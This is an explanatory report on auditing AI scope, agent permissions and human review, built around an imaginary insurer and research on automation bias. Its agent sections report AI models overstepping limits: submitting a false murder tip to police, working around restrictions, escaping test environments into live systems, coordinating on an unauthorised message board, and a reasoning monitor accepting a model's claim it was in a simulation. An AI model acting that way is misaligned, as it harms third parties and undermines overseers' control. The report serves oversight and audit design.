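NIST's *Govern*, the part of its playbook on policies and roles, suggests that an organisation define the purposes and intended uses of its AI systems and document each system's scope, assumptions and limitations, along with plans for managing changes. NIST also recommends an inventory of AI systems, preferably a complete one, because a partial inventory may be less valuable. The framework is voluntary and leaves the level of detail to the organisation, so the insurer could keep its original sentence and still claim to follow the framework. Frontier AI developers can also be vague about scope. A Google DeepMind safety case, discussed in a later section, left the deployment scope undefined.

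### How use drifts while the approval stays on file

In *Board Oversight of AI*, an article on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog, Erpenbach distinguishes procedural continuity from operational continuity. A system has procedural continuity while its approval, documents and place on the risk register remain in force, and operational continuity while it still does the job that somebody reviewed. Erpenbach argues that an organisation can keep procedural continuity and lose operational continuity without noticing.

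Erpenbach describes several ways a system can end up operating outside its authorised scope. Staff may defer to a decision-support tool until its output is in practice the decision. They may start using a program that summarises documents to rank or screen them, which carries different legal risks. Or the supplier may send a routine update that changes the system's behaviour, and nobody reviews it because the paperwork still refers to the original authorisation.

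At the insurer, all of these could happen within a year. The supplier updates the model in March. In May, some handlers begin pasting in doctors' letters because customers keep attaching them. By autumn, a branch office is using the tool's first draft to decide whether to refuse a claim. No manager has decided to widen the scope, so nobody has asked for a new approval.

The shift from supporting decisions to making them is the hardest to detect, because the tasks, users and data stay the same. But it may show up in how often handlers change the drafts. If they changed 30% of drafts in January and 2% in November, the model may have become much better, or the handlers may have started accepting drafts without judging them. A second review of some unchanged drafts would show which.

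Erpenbach recommends "functional continuity review", a periodic check that the system still shapes the same decision and carries the same risk as when the organisation approved it. Boards should treat material model updates, changes of supplier and new connections to other software as events that may reopen an approval. They should also ask who now relies on the system, and record each time whether it still has its approved role.

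This is good advice, although Erpenbach supports it with argument and general examples, which can't show how common drift is. Following it could also become expensive if a supplier updates its model every few weeks. The insurer could rerun a fixed set of old claims after each update and reopen the full approval only if the results changed by more than an agreed amount.

An approval can also be wider than the evidence behind it from the start. At a 2024 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, gave the example of Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned by General Motors. Cruise expanded in San Francisco without enough training on articulated buses, which bend at a joint in the middle, and in March 2023 one of its cars ran into the back of such a bus. Cummings argued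 that nobody should assume a system developed for one context will work in another.

Cruise had permits to drive in San Francisco, so an auditor who only compared the car's route with its permits would have found nothing wrong. The auditor also has to check what the approved setting contains that the tests behind the approval did not.

### Why agents need limits on actions

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. When a chatbot answers a question, a person still decides what to do with the answer, so limiting its topics addresses much of the risk. An agent, however, can act on its own answer. At the insurer, reading a claim file, changing it and paying the claim all concern the same topic, but the payment could cost the company €10,000 before anyone checks it.

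The scope statement for an agent should list the actions it may take alone, those that need a person's approval first, and those it may never take. It should also limit amounts and numbers, since an agent can repeat a mistake very quickly. The limits should be tightest for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a letter or deleting a record.

An organisation can set an AI system's operating scope by listing forbidden actions, or by listing permitted ones and forbidding everything else. A list of forbidden actions can omit a harmful one, as happened in a test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In July 2026 a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating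 accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms. The model came across a police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip.

All of these prohibitions were sensible, and it's hard to blame anyone for not foreseeing a murder tip form. But a list of forbidden actions covers only the actions its writers think of. If Anthropic had allowed the model to read any page but submit forms only on the company's own test sites, the rule would have covered this case even though no one had foreseen it. The drawback is that the test would have been less realistic, which matters when the purpose is to learn how a model behaves on ordinary websites.

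Better wording wouldn't have been enough in every case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a separate incident in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour it disclosed that October to "persistence", where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. An instruction is therefore a weak safeguard for an agent, and an account that lacks permission to send anything is a stronger one.

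### What an auditor can test

To find unapproved systems, the auditor starts with evidence of use and looks for the matching approval, because starting from the inventory would turn up only the systems already on it. At the insurer, network logs show which AI services staff visit, and invoices and expense claims show which ones they pay for. The auditor should also ask existing suppliers whether they have added AI features to software the company already owns. Staff can fill many of the remaining gaps if managers promise not to punish honest answers. If the inventory lists 12 tools, the purchase records show 19 and staff describe 25, the inventory is missing about half of what people use.

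For an approved tool, the auditor checks a random sample of uses against the scope statement. If 14 of 200 randomly chosen letters concern injuries, the best estimate of the breach rate is 7%, and the true rate is probably between about 4% and 11%. The auditor can then find more cases by searching all the letters for words such as "fracture". These cases help to explain who is breaching the scope and why, but they don't count towards the estimate.

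Testing permissions means comparing what an agent's account can do with what its approved task requires and with what the agent has done. Suppose the insurer's IT department set up the tool's account by copying a handler's, so it can send letters and read injury files. If the tool isn't approved to send letters and never has, it hasn't breached that limit, but only an instruction prevents it from doing so. The remedy is to remove the permission. Too few permissions are also a problem, because staff may share a login or find another workaround if the tool can't reach files it needs.

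Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the company reduced how many human and automated accounts had standing access to customer data or to its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

The auditor checks each exception to the scope separately, asking who approved it, on what evidence, and when it ends. An exception without an end date is in effect an extension of the scope, usually with less testing. The auditor should be particularly wary if the manager who approved the exception has targets that depend on it, or if nobody has ever refused a request for one.

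Finally, the auditor measures how long the organisation takes to notice a breach, stop it and tell the people affected. Past incidents provide some of these figures, but they leave out breaches nobody has found yet, so they tend to make detection look better than it is. For a fairer test, the auditor can, with senior managers' agreement, put a fictitious injury claim through the insurer's tool and time how long it takes somebody to object. The auditor should also look at alerts that staff dismissed. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

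### Unauthorised access during security tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of an isolated environment during a security test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated with a contractor from the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack over several days, which OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unauthorised shared message board. A scope statement for a group of agents should therefore cover how they may communicate with each other.

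The disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests, in which a model tries to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

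The tests ran in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither of them knew. Unlike OpenAI, whose barrier had failed, Anthropic was relying on a barrier that didn't exist. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point, noting that by Anthropic's account the models did not "escape".

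An auditor would call the absence of internet access a condition of the approved test, and nobody verified it. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every connection beforehand, monitoring the tests live or reading the logs more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Anthropic could not rely on the affected organisations to detect the incidents, since the two it could reach at first hadn't noticed anything.

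The July review was incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts that METR had requested for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a batch the review had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. METR's request thus exposed the gap before METR had published any findings about the incidents. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on an AI agent to do the searching because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The review had covered the 141,006 runs in which the company believed internet access had been possible, so the search was limited by a mistaken belief about internet access, as the incidents had been caused by one.

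Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside security testing. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is fairly strong evidence, but it depends on a Claude model judging the work of other Claude models. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this.

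METR's agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially lasts eight weeks, and the two parties can agree to extend it. An outside auditor would want access on similar terms.

Anthropic also changed its account of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and behaved recklessly, and that it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. It still thinks that properly isolated environments would have prevented the incidents.

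Its experiments suggest how much a clear scope might help. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when researchers replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised it. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, show that clearing up the misunderstanding wouldn't have removed the risk. The institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default.

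OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that the guardrails on their released products would have caught or blocked the behaviour in their own incidents. Anthropic had left its safeguards off to measure what the models could do without them. That is a legitimate reason, but testing without safeguards makes it far more important to isolate the test environment. Anthropic admitted in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of protection, and that its security drive earlier in the year had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. OpenAI planned stronger network and access protections, more monitoring and a centralised incident response process.

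Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to certain practices. Before each evaluation, the organisation must verify the environment and confirm that the task is possible, because an agent with an impossible task tends to look for other routes. Every prompt must state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries. A monitor that has been told the scope should watch each run and, if it detects a breach, alert a person and end the exercise.

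Anthropic wants partners to phrase these boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction is better because it still applies if somebody misconfigures a machine. A claim would then be false, and the model would have to infer what the testers wanted.

An auditor would count all this as evidence of how the practices are designed. To judge whether they work, the auditor would pick some recent runs, including runs by partners, and look for a record of the check dated before each run. The auditor would then plant a harmless breach and time the response.

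### The delay over the police tip

In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, this time on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers both tests and the company's everyday use of its models. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the security tests. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

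One of these incidents was the false murder tip, which the model submitted on 18 July. The police website's system marked it as spam, so it never reached an investigator. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police told reporters that they heard about it from Anthropic on 7 October, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

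| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | From 27 July |
| The fourth case of unauthorised access | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |

No one at Anthropic noticed the tip for 72 days, and the company then took nine more to tell the police. Nine days is slow for a false statement in a murder case, but a faster notification procedure would have saved at most nine of the 81 days.

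Anthropic's logs contained evidence of the tip from the first day, but even a search of 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to security, had not found it by early September. The search was for unauthorised access to computer systems, which doesn't cover a model filling in a public form. An organisation that searches only for the kind of breach it has already suffered will probably miss other kinds. It would do better to compare a sample of everything its agents did with the list of what they were allowed to do.

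Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. An auditor would ask who decides when the monitoring is reliable enough, and what detection rate and response time they wrote down before testing began.

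## Why do reviewers accept wrong AI conclusions?

A claims handler at the imaginary insurer can read every word of a draft letter with the customer's file open and still approve the wrong accident date. A likely explanation is automation bias, which takes two forms. A reviewer makes an error of commission by following wrong output. For example, the handler may accept a draft's statement that the customer reported an accident too late, although the accident report on the same screen shows otherwise. A reviewer makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the tool didn't flag. If the tool highlights suspicious invoices but misses a forged one, the handler may never look at it.

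### Reasonable trust and rare errors

Following a tool's answer is often sensible. Suppose the tool correctly decides whether a claim was late 99% of the time, and a handler working alone is right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the tool will be right in about 84% of the cases where they disagree, so a handler with only a hunch should usually defer to it. Deference becomes bias when the handler has better evidence, such as the accident report, and gives it too little weight. People can also trust a tool too little, which researchers call disuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause it.

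Errors are hard to catch when they are rare, as they are with a good tool. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a batch of 200 will contain two mistakes on average, and about one batch in seven will contain none. A reviewer who approves all 200 unread will be right 99% of the time, and catching one of the two mistakes raises that only to 99.5%. A manager who looks at overall accuracy would hardly notice whether a reviewer reads the outputs.

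Reviewers get little feedback from their own experience either. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much independent evidence would justify. Each satisfactory use encourages more reliance, while severe failures may be too rare to correct it. They offer this as a hypothesis and don't measure it, but it is consistent with how rarely reviewers would see errors from a more accurate system. If a better model cut the insurer's error rate to 0.1%, far fewer customers would get wrong letters, but a handler would read about a thousand drafts for every mistake.

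### Does accountability make reviewers more careful?

The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both kinds of error in an experiment described in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Using a simplified flight simulator, 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced all but six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right.

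Even so, students did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were. But students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

That correlation suggests that holding people accountable could help. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) and found less bias among students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people answer for probably matters. The insurer's handlers are officially accountable for correct letters, but their manager counts letters per hour.

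Later evidence is mixed. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. Students made more mistakes with an aid that was 60% reliable than with one that was 80% reliable, but the difference disappeared among those held accountable. In a simulator study of professional pilots, however, holding them accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did better, but that might only mean that careful pilots feel accountable.

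Accountability can also encourage people to agree with the machine. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart. Each time, the radiologists said whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI the first time. In the other sessions they saw results that supposedly came from AI programs, but the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong. The analysis covers five radiologists.

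When the false result was "normal" for a patient with lung cancer, the radiologists missed 21% to 33% of the cancers, depending on the session, compared with under 3% of the same cancers without AI. When it was "abnormal" for a healthy patient, they ordered needless scans 86% of the time if they believed the hospital would keep the AI's result on file and 80.5% if they believed the hospital would delete it, compared with 51% without AI. The sample is tiny, with only four wrongly cleared cancers, but the comparison is good because the same people read the same images with and without AI.

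Bernstein and colleagues suspect that radiologists feel safer agreeing with an AI whose result is on record. This matters to auditors because they usually ask for more records. If the insurer's software logs every time a handler overrules the tool, and a manager asks about each one, handlers will learn that agreeing causes less trouble, so the manager should ask about some approvals too.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from accepting wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were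 82% and 46%.

### Doctors given wrong advice by a language model

The radiologists in these experiments saw only a label or a rating. A language model writes confident paragraphs, which could make its mistakes more persuasive. The most detailed trials involve doctors, because researchers can write medical cases with answers that experts agree on.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, a clinical-trials site, the errors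 were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

Specialists scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, and for the doctors' first-choice diagnosis it was about 18 points. These averages cover all six cases, including three in which both groups saw correct advice. If the errors didn't lower scores on those three, the gap on the other three was about twice the average.

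The doctors didn't have to use the recommendations, so a company can't assume that making a tool optional will keep its staff sceptical. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors given flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Doctors can also gain too little from a good model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors either GPT-4 and the usual reference materials or the reference materials alone. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. A reviewer who rejected most of the model's advice would have avoided its errors but lost most of its value.

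An insurer should be cautious about applying these percentages to its own staff. Half of the flawed group's cases in Pakistan contained an error, while the insurer's handlers might see an error in one case in a hundred, and people who rarely see mistakes are probably worse at spotting them. Models newer than GPT-4o also make fewer and different mistakes. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

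### Explanations and confidence scores

To tell whether a remedy works, an auditor needs to know how often reviewers accept wrong output and how often they accept right output. A remedy that makes reviewers reject more of everything will catch more errors, but only by making them more suspicious. If the AI is usually right, a remedy that makes reviewers agree with it more often can raise overall accuracy without helping them find mistakes.

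Few trials report both figures, but *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) does. In the trial, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, as a ranked list of five with short justifications, or with step-by-step reasoning.

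| What radiologists saw | How often GPT-4's first choice was right | How often they followed it when it was wrong | How often they followed it when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single diagnosis | 75% | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| A ranked list of five | 65% | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 91–94% |

The ranges in the table depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12 points ahead of those without AI and 7 points ahead of those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

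That reading fits the comparison with the ranked list, but not the comparison with the single diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when GPT-4 explained its steps as when it gave only a single diagnosis. The extra accuracy seems to have come from better advice and from radiologists agreeing more often with correct advice. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and not always the same ones, so this is suggestive at best. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit.

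In another experiment, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a deliberately biased AI model. The clinicians diagnosed 61.7% of cases correctly when they saw only its predictions and 63.9% when they also saw explanations, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The improvement was not statistically significant.

*Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that may account for such results, namely that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A paragraph about why a claim was late gives the insurer's handler more to read but nothing to check it against. If the draft instead shows the line of the accident report with the date, the handler can see the mistake in seconds. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise recommend showing the exact passages that support a claim.

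A confidence score can direct a reviewer's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it wrong. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. The ratings were averaged from three AI models of different families. Doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

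This is the most promising result for an organisation that already uses AI, since software can add a traffic light to every draft. But Qazi and colleagues tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which one helped. The overall score also doesn't show how many wrong recommendations the doctors rejected. And if all the models share a mistake, the light will be green, which could make the mistake harder to catch.

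### Deciding first, training and warnings

Another remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't eliminate the problem. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared people's readings of X-rays before and after they saw an AI's opinion. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 points. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 among students, so some people gave up correct answers they had already reached.

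Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer may also benefit less from good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones barely helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. For the insurer, the main objection is that a handler who must decide each claim before opening the draft does nearly all the work the tool was supposed to save. The insurer could keep the method for large refusals and a random sample of other claims.

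The Pakistani trial shows that wrong AI advice can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of general AI training, although it can't show how untrained doctors would have done. General familiarity with AI may not help much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong advice on easy identification tasks less often than members of the public did, but that a person's background in AI made no significant difference. West Point selects its cadets and trains them in many things, so the comparison can't show whether selection or some part of the training protected them.

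Some evidence supports more specific training. In another experiment, Skitka gave groups of students, 144 in all, different training. Some were told that they could check the aid's instructions against their gauges, and others that they must. The rest were also taught about the two kinds of automation error and how to avoid them. This last group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could check. Telling students that they must check made no significant difference by itself. None of the training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid didn't alert them.

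That matters for the EU's AI Act, which calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may help the insurer's handlers doubt a wrong date in a draft, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it to help them find the forged invoice. Skitka also found that working in pairs didn't reduce either kind of error. But her pairs shared a screen and a task, and two people who judge a case separately might do better.

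General warnings have worked least well. Half of Skitka's students saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, and it had no effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed incorrect advice about chest X-rays even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. The junior solicitor at Pinsent Masons also ignored repeated warnings from an AI tool. A warning that appears on every output doesn't help the reader find the wrong ones, whereas a traffic light at least varies from case to case.

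### Can people do what oversight rules assume?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued from this kind of evidence that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight such policies assign to them. The policies can then legitimise flawed systems. An agency that couldn't otherwise justify a controversial algorithm can point to the official who has the final say, and when the algorithm fails, the agency and the supplier can blame that official.

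Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works, and then to submit its case to public review.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept much of this in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, but they think oversight can work if an organisation explicitly assigns the job and ensures the overseer has enough time, competence and authority, which an accountable person also needs. They would judge the oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

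They also don't expect one person to catch everything. A radiologist corrects individual reports, a developer can watch for a gradual decline in accuracy across thousands of them, and a compliance officer can demand changes to the system. This partly addresses the problem of rare errors, because a pattern that no single reviewer could notice may be obvious in the combined data.

The two sides disagree mainly about what to do while evidence is missing. Gaube and colleagues provide a framework and a template, but no test showing that oversight built this way reduces harm, and they leave open what should happen where effective oversight is impossible. Green argues that the agency shouldn't use the system in that case. His position is stronger where a wrong decision could deprive someone of their liberty or income. For a tool that drafts letters about dented doors, it would be reasonable to start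 with imperfect review and measure how well it works.

### Planting errors in the review queue

An auditor can measure this directly by putting drafts with known errors among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test security staff in a similar way, using software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

At the insurer, the auditor copies some old drafts and changes one fact in each so that it contradicts the customer's file. Two experienced handlers, who have the file and know that something is wrong, confirm that they can find each error. The auditor should also include omissions, such as a draft that doesn't mention a second driver. The planted drafts then enter the queue at random times, and the software blocks those letters even if a handler approves them.

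Suppose handlers catch 42 of 60 planted errors. Their estimated catch rate is 70%, and the true rate is probably between about 57% and 80%. If they also corrected 70 real mistakes in the same month, there were probably about 100 real mistakes, of which about 30 reached customers. This estimate assumes that the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones. The auditor can check this only roughly, by modelling the planted errors on past complaints.

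The auditor also needs to count the correct drafts that handlers wrongly changed or rejected, because a handler who rejected every draft would catch all 60 planted errors without distinguishing good drafts from bad ones.

The auditor should spread planted errors thinly over weeks. Planting more errors at once gives a more precise result, but ten in a batch of 200 would raise the total number of errors from about two to twelve, and handlers would soon start looking for them. Even with the errors spread out, the test covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

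Testing reviewers in secret raises an ethical problem. Bernstein and colleagues told their radiologists a cover story, with an ethics board's approval, and explained the deception afterwards. They had to exclude a sixth radiologist, who had partly seen through it. An employer should be more open, because staff can't easily refuse to take part. It can tell them that planted errors will appear occasionally, without saying when. This may make handlers more careful than usual, which is a benefit while the tests continue, but if the tests stop, the results will overstate how careful the department normally is.

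The insurer should also promise beforehand not to use the results to discipline individuals. With 60 errors spread over 20 handlers, each would see about three, and someone who missed two might have been unlucky. In a hospital, the auditor should plant errors only in old or invented cases kept separate from patient care, because a missed error could injure someone.

For every error that a handler missed, the auditor checks the log to see whether the handler had opened the document that contradicted the draft. If so, the insurer could change how the screen presents the evidence, or train handlers on that kind of mistake. If the handler never opened it, the auditor should find out whether they had time to.

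## What happens to review when there is too little time?

Whether the imaginary insurer's handlers have time to open a customer's file depends largely on three quantities: V, the number of outputs that need review each week; L, the hours it takes to review one output properly; and C, the hours reviewers have for this work each week. The team can review everything properly only if V × L is no more than C. The coverage ratio, C/(VL), is the reviewer time available divided by the time needed to review every output properly.

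In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) argues from this condition that human review becomes nominal once AI output persistently exceeds what reviewers can check. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is hardly in doubt, but no one can predict from the ratio alone how many mistakes will get through, because that depends on what reviewers do when they run short of time. Review can also be poor when the ratio is above one, since people with plenty of time can still show automation bias.

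### A few careful reviews or many quick ones

In an invented example, the insurer's tool drafts 1,200 letters a week and a proper review takes 15 minutes, so the department needs 300 hours a week to review them all. It has 150, which makes the coverage ratio 0.5. If 4% of the drafts contain a serious error, that is 48 letters a week. With 300 hours and a detection rate of 80%, handlers would catch about 38 of them. With 150 hours, the result depends on how handlers spend the time.

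| How handlers spend 150 hours | Assumed detection rate | Errors caught | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half of the letters, 15 minutes each | 80% | 19 | 29 |
| All the letters, 7.5 minutes each | 50% | 24 | 24 |
| All the letters, 7.5 minutes each | 30% | 14 | 34 |
| The riskiest half, containing 36 of the 48 errors, 15 minutes each | 80% | 29 | 19 |

Reading everything quickly catches more errors than reading a random half carefully if the quick detection rate is more than half the careful rate. Here that threshold is 40%. The insurer can find out whether the handlers exceed it by planting errors and measuring how many they catch under each time allowance. The detection rate may drop suddenly as time gets shorter, because some checks take a minimum amount of time. A handler who needs three minutes to find the accident report but has only two will probably skip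 it.

If the insurer selects letters by risk, careful review of half of them beats a quick read with 50% detection when that half contains more than 30 of the 48 errors. To choose that half, the insurer needs a signal that is related to errors, such as past error rates for each type of claim. It should also consider how much harm a mistake would do, because wrongly refusing to pay €9,000 is worse than getting the date of a courtesy car wrong. But a department that reads only the letters it considers risky learns nothing about the rest, so it should use some of its review time to check a random sample of those.

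The inputs should be checked as carefully as the result. Four full-time handlers might be contracted for a total of 150 hours a week, but if phone calls, meetings and holidays take a third of that, the real coverage ratio is 0.33. A weekly total also doesn't show peaks, such as the Monday after a hailstorm.

L has to include the time handlers spend correcting a bad draft. Naito divides the load into working out what kind of statement a passage makes, judging it, and responding to it. A more accurate model may reduce the judging but not necessarily the other two parts.

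An auditor should check especially carefully where the figure for L came from. If a manager gets it by dividing the available hours by the number of letters, "proper review" takes 7.5 minutes and the coverage ratio is exactly one, however overworked the handlers are. A better method is to give experienced handlers drafts with planted errors, vary the time allowed, and see how long they need to reach the detection rate the insurer wants.

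### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Some of the best evidence on hurried review comes from patent examination. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) studied the US Patent Office, which gives examiners less time per application each time it promotes them. For an application in artificial intelligence, the office allowed 45.1 hours at a junior grade and 23.4 hours at the top grade in the study.

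Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, using nearly 1.2 million applications handled by about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners are unlikely to have received better applications.

As their time fell by about half, examiners' grant rates rose by 19 percentage points, or by 10 after adjusting for years of experience. They also searched less for earlier inventions and issued fewer obviousness rejections, which take especially long because an examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. Inventors who won US patents from promoted examiners were less likely to win protection for the same inventions in Europe and Japan. The patent offices there apply similar standards but spend more on each application, so the extra American patents were probably weaker.

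The extra decisions went in one direction because an examiner who can't give a reason for refusing a patent must grant it, and a grant needs almost no written justification. In much AI review, approving is also easier than correcting. The insurer's handler can approve a draft with one click but has to find the evidence and rewrite a paragraph to correct it. A shortage of time will therefore probably lead to more approvals rather than a random mix of mistakes.

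The study has some weaknesses. In a comment to the Patent Office, Frakes and Wasserman cautioned that the effect of promotion is very hard to separate from that of experience, especially at the lower grades. The most senior promotions also let examiners sign off on more of their own work, although grant rates rose after earlier promotions that didn't. The study can't show whether people who are short of time rely more on an AI's advice, and neither can the trial of doctors in Pakistan, which gave them all the same 75 minutes.

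### Health insurers' doctors and case managers

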